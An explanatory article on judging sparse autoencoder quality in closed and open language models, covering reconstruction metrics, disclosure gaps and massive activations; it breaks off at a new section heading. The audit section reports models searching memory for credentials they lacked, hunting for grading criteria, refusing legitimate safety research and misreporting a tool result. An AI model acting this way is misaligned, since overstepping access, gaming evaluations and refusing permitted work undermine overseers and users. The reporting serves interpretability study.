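# Comparing sparse autoencoder quality between closed and open language models

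## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is its quality hard to judge?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can recognise. The language model being studied, called the subject model, handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and many of the dictionary's entries respond to something a person can name. At the AI developer Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found an entry for the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures (*Scaling Monosemanticity*).

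Companies and independent researchers both train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and publish figures on their quality. Some of the companies' figures concern closed models, whose weights (the learned numbers that define a model) and activations only the developer can inspect. Independent researchers mostly have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two sets of figures look alike, but whether they can be compared depends on what each figure measures, and that depends on what an SAE does.

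### Activations and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the vector that connects these layers. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An engineer could rotate the whole vector space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to stand for anything in particular.

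Here, a feature means a concept that the subject model represents. The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength.

A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more than *n* features by letting their directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the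 time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Overlapping features interfere with each other, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. Rare features interfere less because they seldom occur together. The same researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. SAEs assume that a good deal does. If activations are sums of a few directions out of very many, a procedure that searches for such sums may find the directions.

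### The encoder, the decoder and a worked example

An SAE has two halves. Write **x** for an activation with *n* entries and *M* for the number of dictionary entries, with *M* much larger than *n*. The encoder turns **x** into *M* numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds **x** from them:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the *M* units is a latent. Its direction is one column of W_dec, and its entry in **z** gives how strongly it is active. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because a latent may not match a feature of the subject model.

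In an invented example, the activation **x** = (1, 1, 0.8, 3) has four dimensions and the autoencoder has six latents. The encoder takes the dot product of **x** with each latent's direction and subtracts 1. The function σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and b_dec is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | After subtracting 1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
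| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |

Only latents 4 and 5 are active, so the decoder adds 2.0 times direction 4 to 1.9 times direction 5 and gets x̂ = (0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 2.95). The squared error is 0.03, compared with a squared length of 11.64 for **x**. If latent 4 were usually active on French text and latent 5 on contracts, a researcher would guess that the token came from a French contract.

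### Keeping few latents active

Nothing in the equations forces **z** to be sparse, so the training has to. The older method adds an L1 penalty, and the SAE then learns to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where the first term is the squared error, the second adds up the activities of all latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. One would rather penalise the number of active latents, but a count moves in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The L1 penalty does have a slope. It also charges for the size of each activity as well as for its presence, so the SAE learns to underestimate, an effect called shrinkage. And it leaves a loophole, since the SAE could make every activity small and every direction long, leaving the output unchanged while the penalty falls. Templeton and colleagues closed it by multiplying each activity by the length of its direction.

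TopK doesn't use the penalty. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues keep the *k* largest entries for each token and set the others to zero, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the sparsity directly. This makes TopK somewhat rigid, because every token gets exactly *k* latents regardless of how many it needs.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents. The loss on a single activation gives no useful slope for learning the threshold, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly as the threshold moves. The method estimates that change from values close to the threshold. On Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, the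 resulting SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity.

The worked example shows the reason for a threshold. Without the subtraction of 1, ReLU would leave five of the six latents active, three of them weakly. TopK with *k* = 2 would still pick latents 4 and 5, and so would JumpReLU with a threshold of, say, 2. (Their values, 3.0 and 2.9, would then be too large, because the two directions overlap. The encoder would have to learn weights that allow for it.)

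Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder works through a few active latents, but it takes the input of one of the subject model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

The width of a sparse autoencoder is its number of latents, six in the example. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which was two for the single token above. A dead latent is one that never activates over a large sample, which Gao and colleagues set at ten million tokens. Dead latents count toward the width but don't help reconstruction, and in OpenAI's tests they made up as much as 90% of a dictionary without countermeasures. Any quality figure depends on both width and L0, because reconstruction is easier with more latents to choose from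 or more of them active at once. As L0 approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial.

### Four kinds of score and no answer key

Researchers score SAEs in four main ways. Reconstruction scores, of which variance explained is the most common, measure how close x̂ comes to **x**. Downstream loss measures how much worse the subject model predicts text when x̂ replaces **x** inside it. Automated interpretability scores measure how well a second language model, given a written explanation of a latent, predicts where that latent activates. Task benchmarks, such as the public suite SAEBench, test whether the latents help with tasks like detecting a known concept or editing a fact.

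All four are proxies for whether the dictionary contains the subject model's own features, which nobody can check directly because nobody has a list of those features. Templeton and colleagues concede that it "isn't really clear" what the true objective is, or how they would know that they had traded error against sparsity well. A year later, Gemma Scope 2 still reports no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. The term "feature" is also hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions and settles, loosely, on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but nobody can use that definition to test a given model.

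An extreme case from OpenAI's researchers proves that a better combination of error and sparsity need not mean a better dictionary. If the example above had a seventh latent pointing exactly along (1, 1, 0.8, 3), that latent alone could rebuild the activation with no error, improving on the earlier result in both error and sparsity. A dictionary with such a latent for every possible activation would be infinitely wide, with an L0 of one and perfect reconstruction. Gao and colleagues call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would be a lookup table, and would no longer show that a French contract and a French poem have anything in common. Its downstream loss would still be perfect, since the subject model would get back exactly the activations it started with. No real SAE is anywhere near this limit.

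The two remaining kinds of score avoid this problem but have others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a latent can have a clear description without playing any part in what the network computes. Task benchmarks require someone to choose the concepts in advance. Gao and colleagues built such a benchmark from 61 classification tasks, and say its major limitation is that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

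Researchers can get around the missing list of true features by making artificial data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each artificial activation. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct width and L0. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three had latents pointing close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, explained variance did not distinguish the four types. All of them explained about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7%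 and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features, some of which occur together and some of which are special cases of others. The SAEs whose latents best matched the true features reconstructed the data poorly, while a type that picks its latents one after another reconstructed it well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the features. Artificial data of this kind satisfy the linear hypothesis by construction, but a real model may not. Failure on such data is therefore more informative than success, because an SAE that cannot find features under ideal conditions is unlikely to find them elsewhere.

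Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, mainly from the open-weight Gemma 2 2B. The true features of real activations are unknown, so they compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones, in which either the directions or the patterns of activation stayed random or close to it. The handicapped SAEs should do badly if the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, but they came close to normal SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. SAEs with the mildest handicap did learn something, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to adapt to the data. Even so, a gap of 0.03 gives little reason to believe that a high score shows an SAE has found real features.

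### Checking a score from outside

If no single score can establish how good an SAE is, it helps to compute several on one's own text and to compare the dictionary with alternatives such as these handicapped ones. This requires the SAE's weights and activations from the subject model. Measuring downstream loss also requires a way to put x̂ back into the model and run the remaining layers.

Outsiders can test an SAE themselves when both the SAE and the model's weights are public. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for example, provides downloadable SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google measured reconstruction and downstream loss on 2,048 passages drawn from the same kind of text it used to train Gemma 3. An outsider can check whether and by how much the results differ on other text, and can train another SAE on the same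 layer to see whether it does better.

Outsiders rely on the developer's report to judge an SAE trained on a closed model. OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open-weight model, but for its GPT-4 SAE it released only a viewer for browsing the text that activates each latent. Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition. Publishing an SAE's weights would not by itself let outsiders check its quality scores, because the encoder needs the model's activations as input, and those exist only on the developer's machines.

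## What have developers published about dictionaries trained on closed models?

Anthropic published a detailed account of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet on May 21, 2024, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4 on June 6. Anthropic has since used SAEs to look for deception and other unwanted behaviour in new models, but its descriptions of the SAEs used in two of those audits, both from 2026, contain almost no figures.

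### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model in Anthropic's range. This was the model customers were using, already fine-tuned from a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researchers took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. They expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. They also hoped to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which the model spreads a feature across several layers.

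The researchers trained three SAEs on text alone, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. Before training, they multiplied every activation by a single constant, chosen so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, and they set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 5. Anyone copying the setup needs both the scaling and λ, because doubling the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same λ would give a less sparse SAE. For the largest SAE, they used a scaling analysis to choose the number of training steps that would make best use of their computing budget. They don't give the number of training tokens alongside these settings.

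Templeton and colleagues report the same two limits for all three SAEs: on average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but readers can't tell from these limits how much better it reconstructs. An SAE that explained 65% of the variance with 290 active latents would meet them, and so would a much better one that explained 80% with 100. Larger SAEs did reach a lower training loss, but that loss is the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

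"Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that roughly 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million working latents, so the largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. The researchers expected that better training could reduce the share of dead latents.

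Templeton and colleagues left out the model's size and the units on some plots, and they used a simplified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They link all three decisions to the "safety and competitive reasons" for which Anthropic keeps the model proprietary, but don't say which reason applies to which decision.

Outsiders who don't know how many dimensions the residual stream has can't work out how many latents the dictionary has per dimension, or how close 300 active latents come to the point where reconstruction is trivial. Those 300 latents would equal 39% of the number of dimensions in a model with 768 dimensions, but only 3% in one with 10,000.

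Besides these figures, Anthropic published example texts for individual latents, including randomly sampled texts and those that activate the latent most strongly. Templeton and colleagues also released a paper version in May 2026, with the same setup figures as the original.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer near the end, where many features should be present, but not so near that the model had already specialised in predicting the next token. The SAE was so large that they had to split it 512 ways to train it.

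OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-4 on passages of only 64 tokens, so the SAE was never trained on activations from deep inside a long document. They acknowledge that such short passages may not bring out the model's most interesting behaviour. They also subtracted the average of each activation's entries from that activation, then scaled the result to a length of one. This removes the differences in length between activations, which Anthropic preserves by scaling them all by a single constant.

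The GPT-4 dictionary is a TopK SAE, but the main text doesn't state its *k*. The reconstruction error appears only as a point on a graph of error against width, without a number. Gao and colleagues publish an equation that predicts the error of a GPT-4 SAE from its width and *k*, but it describes SAEs trained until they stop improving. They ran out of computing power before the 16-million-latent SAE reached that stage, so they could not include it in the series they used to study width. All the figures for this SAE, OpenAI's largest, therefore describe a dictionary that more training would probably have improved.

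Only 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest. They credit two changes to the training. In the first, they initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent begins by detecting the same direction it adds to the reconstruction.

The second is an extra term in the loss. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never makes it into the top *k* has no effect on the output, so training doesn't adjust it and it stays dead. At each step, the researchers take the error left by the living latents, **x** − x̂, and reconstruct it from the dead latents that came closest to the top *k*, typically 512 of them. They add the squared error of this reconstruction to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. Dead latents then learn to represent what the living ones miss, and some come back into use. The extra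 term adds about 10% to the compute needed for training.

OpenAI's dictionary has about 15 million working latents and Anthropic's has about 12 million, although Anthropic's is twice as wide. An SAE's advertised width can therefore be a poor guide to how many directions it uses. Even the count of working latents is lenient, since it includes any latent that activates once in ten million tokens.

Gao and colleagues give figures for downstream loss, which Templeton and colleagues leave out of their account of the training. They report that 98.2% of the loss was recovered. By a measure they prefer, the loss equaled that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They also ran their benchmark of 61 classification tasks on GPT-4 dictionaries of three widths (about 128 thousand, 1 million and 16 million latents), looking for the one latent that best separated the two answers in each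 task. The scores improved throughout training and beat those of single entries of the residual stream. In the widest dictionary, latents useful for these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

Much of the remaining evidence on quality in the OpenAI paper comes from GPT-2 small. The researchers used that model to test whether simple text patterns could explain when a latent activates, how much of the model's performance remains when those explanations replace the latents, and whether removing one latent changes the prediction of only a few words. They state that their results were either qualitatively similar on both models or came from only one of them. For these three tests, the paper reports figures for GPT-2 small, an open-weight model from 2019, but not for GPT-4.

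There is some reason to think GPT-4's figures would have been worse. Most latents in the GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable to the researchers, even on randomly chosen text. In the GPT-4 dictionary they found more complex latents, such as some that respond to a concept in several languages or to algebraic rings. But they list as a limitation that a large share of random activations, "especially in GPT-4", do not yet fit a single meaning well enough. These are impressions rather than scores, but they are more credible because the researchers had the most to gain from a better result.

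In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI acknowledges that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid. It also says that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents. If so, the 16 million latents in its GPT‑4 dictionary are at best a small sample.

Anyone can use OpenAI's viewer to read text that activates a given GPT-4 latent, such as one that responds to phrases about people and things being flawed. OpenAI gives no reason in its announcement for withholding the GPT-4 SAE's weights. Releasing them would have revealed how many dimensions GPT-4's residual stream has at that layer, because the decoder matrix has one row for each dimension.

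### SAEs in safety audits

Developers describe how they tested a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes a section on white-box investigations, in which researchers examine a model's internals as well as its output. According to the company's later card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in 2026, Anthropic trained the SAE for such an investigation about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. It used a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic then applied the same SAE to other snapshots and found that "reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable".

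That remark about stability is the description's only statement about the SAE's quality, and it doesn't include a number. It would be true of an SAE that explained 50% of the variance on every snapshot, or of one that explained 90%. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes that model's SAE in almost the same words, but without the remark about stability. Neither description includes the width, L0, number of training tokens, share of dead latents or any quality score.

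Both cards cover Anthropic's use of the latents in much more detail. Anthropic used an automated pipeline to build pairs of contrasting texts for each concept on a list that included deception, distress and the suspicion of being tested. It then identified the latents that corresponded to each concept and monitored their activations on transcripts from post-training.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did this on a larger scale than before. It recorded each latent's highest activation on each sampled transcript and flagged the transcript if that activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which a latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, a latent that Anthropic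 labels "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task was scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it discovered this way, but never trained the model directly on latent activity.

Examples like this are good evidence that some latents are useful, but they don't measure the quality of the dictionary as a whole. Anthropic picked them from a larger number and doesn't report alongside them how many flags were false alarms or how many similar episodes its latents missed. Anthropic does give one rate in the Opus 4.6 card, where a class of latents connected with suspicion of being tested activated "for non-spurious reasons" on about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. It doesn't give the number of spurious activations, so nobody outside the company can calculate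 how often these latents activated correctly.

One case from the same card shows that latents alone can mislead researchers. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a maths problem and a tool that returned the wrong answer, 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Latents related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected the model of deliberately misleading the user. They then used a second method, which traces how one internal feature influences another on the way to an output. The results suggested a more innocent cause, that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and drew on that answer when it wrote its reply. The deception latents were active after the model had given its number, and Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy only then.

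Anthropic's steering experiments are stronger evidence because they test cause and effect. Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing what changes. In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched a running program's memory for them. Anthropic replayed the episode while steering with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code". When the latent's direction was subtracted, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. The latent evidently affects behaviour, but someone who knew only its label could not have predicted that adding and subtracting its direction would both reduce the search.

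Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training. If the same is true of Opus 4.6, the stability Anthropic reports for that model's SAE is less reassuring, because an SAE could reconstruct activations equally well across snapshots while some of its latents came to affect the model's behavior differently.

OpenAI also used an SAE to investigate behaviour in its 2025 study of GPT-4o's persona features, which relate to the character the model adopts. In November 2026, Anthropic still used interpretability research as part of its evidence for the safety of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

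### The record so far

The table shows what the two companies published about the SAEs for four closed models. A dash means the developer gives no figure in its main description of the SAE.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Layer | Halfway through | Five-sixths through | About two-thirds through | About two-thirds through |
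| Width (latents) | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million | — | — |
| Training tokens | — | 40 billion | — | — |
| L0 | Under 300 | — | — | — |
| Reconstruction | At least 65% of variance explained | A point on a graph | "Stable" across snapshots | — |
| Downstream loss | — | 98.2% recovered; equal to 10% of GPT-4's training compute | — | — |
| Dead latents | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% | — | — |
| Released | Example texts for individual latents | Code and a viewer | Example texts for a few latents | Example texts for a few latents |
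| Withheld | Model size, units on some plots | SAE weights | No statement | No statement |

Even the two fuller columns, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have few rows in common. Both companies give a layer, a width and a share of dead latents. Anthropic also gives limits for L0 and variance explained but no downstream figure, while OpenAI gives a downstream figure but neither of the other two. Readers can't use these figures to decide which dictionary is better, even if the same score means the same thing on both models.

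### Fewer figures, more at stake

Judging by these two cards, Anthropic disclosed less about its SAEs in 2026 than in 2024, partly because the documents are of different kinds. The 2024 publication was a research paper about SAEs, for readers who wanted to know how to train one. A system card covers all of a developer's tests of a model, and the SAE is one tool among several. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also uses directions that represent emotions and personality traits, and a version of the model trained to describe activations in plain English.

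Still, the company could report L0 and variance explained in a single sentence. It must already have the numbers for Opus 4.6, because it needed them to establish that error and sparsity stayed stable.

The figures also matter more than they did in 2024, because Anthropic now draws conclusions about safety from the latents, including from latents that are not active. Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. In one case it refused to help make tests more realistic, on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations. The stated reason made so little sense that researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. They looked for latents related to concealment, deception or false excuses, and Anthropic reports finding none of concern apart from those already active on the user's request.

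How reassuring that is depends on how much the SAE misses. If it explained at least 65% of the variance, as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs did, up to 35% would lie outside the reconstruction, and a sign of deception could be there. A dead latent wouldn't reveal it either. Anthropic checked its interpretation of the refusal with another method, which also suggested that the model considered the request harmful. But readers of the card can't judge the evidence from the missing latents without knowing how complete the dictionary is.

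Anthropic still publishes scores for some SAEs. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's informal research notes from June, Der, Kamath and Thompson address a practical problem with using SAEs in audits. An ordinary SAE lists the active latents separately for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. They instead averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, so that each turn has just one list.

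They compared this SAE with an ordinary one by giving the active latents from each to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. When asked to identify the right turn from ten, the judge succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE's latents and 74% with the new one's. But when asked which set of latents described a turn more completely, it preferred the new SAE's 77% of the time. Both SAEs were trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The notes describe SAEs as a valuable tool for studying Anthropic's own models, but these scores don't measure the quality of the SAEs Anthropic uses on Claude.

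Google's figures in Gemma Scope 2 likewise say nothing about how well the method works on Gemini, the company's closed family.

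## Can reconstruction error be compared between two models?

Of the two detailed accounts of SAEs trained on closed models, only Anthropic's gives a reconstruction score, at least 65% of the variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers have published scores of 77% and 99.96% for open-weight models. These scores don't show that Anthropic's dictionaries are worse, because variance explained also depends on how the subject model spreads its variance and how the researchers averaged over tokens. With the same text and settings, it is a fair measure of which of two SAEs reconstructs a single model more closely, but it usually isn't a fair way to compare SAEs trained on different models.

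### From squared error to variance explained

The raw measure is the mean squared error:

MSE = average over tokens of ‖x − x̂‖²

Reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, so raw values aren't comparable even within one model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's earlier suite of SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. It notes that activation lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites, the places within a layer where researchers read off activations.

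A normalized error divides the MSE by the error of some simple baseline. The usual baseline ignores the token and always predicts the mean activation, x̄. That gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Variance explained = 1 − FVU

OpenAI's "normalized MSE" and Google's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) both divide an SAE's squared reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. Variance explained is one minus this ratio, so an SAE that does no better than the mean scores 0%, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

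Some researchers use zero as the baseline instead. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a study of how a transformer's activations correlate over the course of a text, still uses the usual name "explained variance" for the share of the activations' squared length that the SAE recovers. The average squared length equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean, so this version divides the error by a larger number and never gives a lower score. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, an SAE that explains 70% of the variance recovers 85% of the squared length. Templeton and colleagues give no formula or baseline with their 65% figure, although the word "variance" suggests that they used the mean.

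### One constant for all tokens, or one for each

Developers also rescale activations before training, and they do it differently.

| | Scaling | Baseline | Weight of a long activation in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | Subtract the average of the activation's own entries, then scale it to length 1 | Mean activation | Same as any other |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Multiply all activations by one constant, so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions | Not stated with the figure | Grows with its squared length |
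| Google (Gemma Scope 2) | Multiply all activations by one constant, so that the average squared length is 1 | Mean activation of the dataset | Grows with its squared length |

The difference between Anthropic's scaling and Google's changes the raw error but not the variance explained. Multiplying every activation by a constant *c* multiplies both the error and the variance by *c*², which cancels in their ratio. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an error equal to 30% of the activations' average squared length is an MSE of about 1,229 on Anthropic's scale and 0.3 on Google's. Google rescales so that the same training settings work at different layers and sites. After training, it builds the constant into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations.

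OpenAI's scaling doesn't cancel out because each token has its own constant. An invented two-token example, with a baseline of zero to keep the arithmetic short, shows how much this can matter.

| Token | Length | Squared length | Relative squared error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

Scaling all tokens by one constant gives an error of 10.5 out of 101, or 10.4%. Scaling each token to length 1 gives the average of 10% and 50%, which is 30%, for the same SAE and text. If the errors were swapped, with 50% on the long token and 10% on the short one, the shared constant would give the worse score, 49.6% against 30%. Converting one kind of score into the other requires the length and error of each token.

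Real activations can resemble the first case. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that activations at the first position of a text were more than ten times as long as the others in most layers, and especially easy to reconstruct. They believe a main effect of their scaling is to give these first tokens less weight.

A good argument for OpenAI's choice is that most modern transformers normalize an activation before each layer processes it, so the layer's input depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested this by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by the divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the swap.

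But length can still matter. Each layer adds its output to the unnormalized activation, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. On one of Naihin and Stambler's eight concept-detection tests, a test of sentiment, an SAE that was sensitive to length did better than one that mostly ignored it. Both conventions are defensible, but scores computed under one aren't comparable with scores computed under the other.

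### When one direction holds most of the variance

The long activations in GPT-2 small are an example of massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. When no earlier token is relevant to an attention head, the head can direct its attention to one of these tokens. The large values fall in the same few dimensions each time, so most of the variance in the model's activations can lie along a single direction.

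Two SAEs can explain very different shares of variance even if they do equally well on everything except one easy direction. For example, if one direction held 90% of a model's variance, an SAE that reconstructed it perfectly and captured half of the remaining 10% would explain 95% in total. If a second model had no such direction, an SAE that captured half of its variance would explain only 50%.

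Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in ten open-weight models, from GPT-2 and the small Pythia models up to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions. The direction along which a model's activations vary most, its first principal component, held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If *w* is that share, the total splits exactly:

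FVU = w × FVU(first component) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

The SAEs rebuilt the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the error on the rest is about FVU / (1 − w). In the invented example, that is 5% divided by 0.1, or 50%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the measured models.

Qwen-2.5-7B was the most extreme case. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, which would rank them first by the usual score, but they left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. That was at the top of the range for Delisle and Tan's SAEs, which left between 12% and 33% of this variance unexplained.

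Delisle and Tan also show that very different dictionaries can get a score like this. TopK has many equally good ways to build one dominant direction from several latents, and training runs that differ only in their random start settle on different ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second run. Matches were more common among ordinary latents, whereas one would hope for the opposite from a method that finds a model's real features.

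Massive activations can also lower the score when an SAE reconstructs them poorly, as the SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* do. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens had very long activations, but these tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The study therefore leaves out every token whose activation has a squared length more than 20 times the layer's median. This changed the score by less than 0.03 for each of the other four models. An SAE could reconstruct such activations poorly because they were left out of its training data. Alibaba's Qwen Team removed extremely long activations from the training data for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its suite of open SAEs, to keep training stable. The team found them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

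Naihin and Stambler report a stranger case, also on Qwen3-8B. Their ordinary SAE explained 77.0% of the variance overall. But on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, it scored −184 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. Errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would pull any ordinary average far below zero, so the 77.0% must come from a different set of tokens or a different way of combining them. An outsider who saw only the 77.0% would have no reason to suspect a problem.

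Dropping the worst tokens is not enough to make two models comparable. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Google masks special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, when it scores Gemma Scope 2. Delisle and Tan still found that the FVU outside the first component was about 2.1 times the total FVU for those dictionaries. If the SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, this ratio implies that the component still holds about half of the variance. In some other released dictionaries, normalization had made the effect much smaller.

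A better solution is to report the error outside the first component as well. Developers can also remove that component from the activations before training the SAE, then add the component back at the end. When Delisle and Tan did this, the error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 0.8% and 4.9% in the other models they tested.

### Width and sparsity

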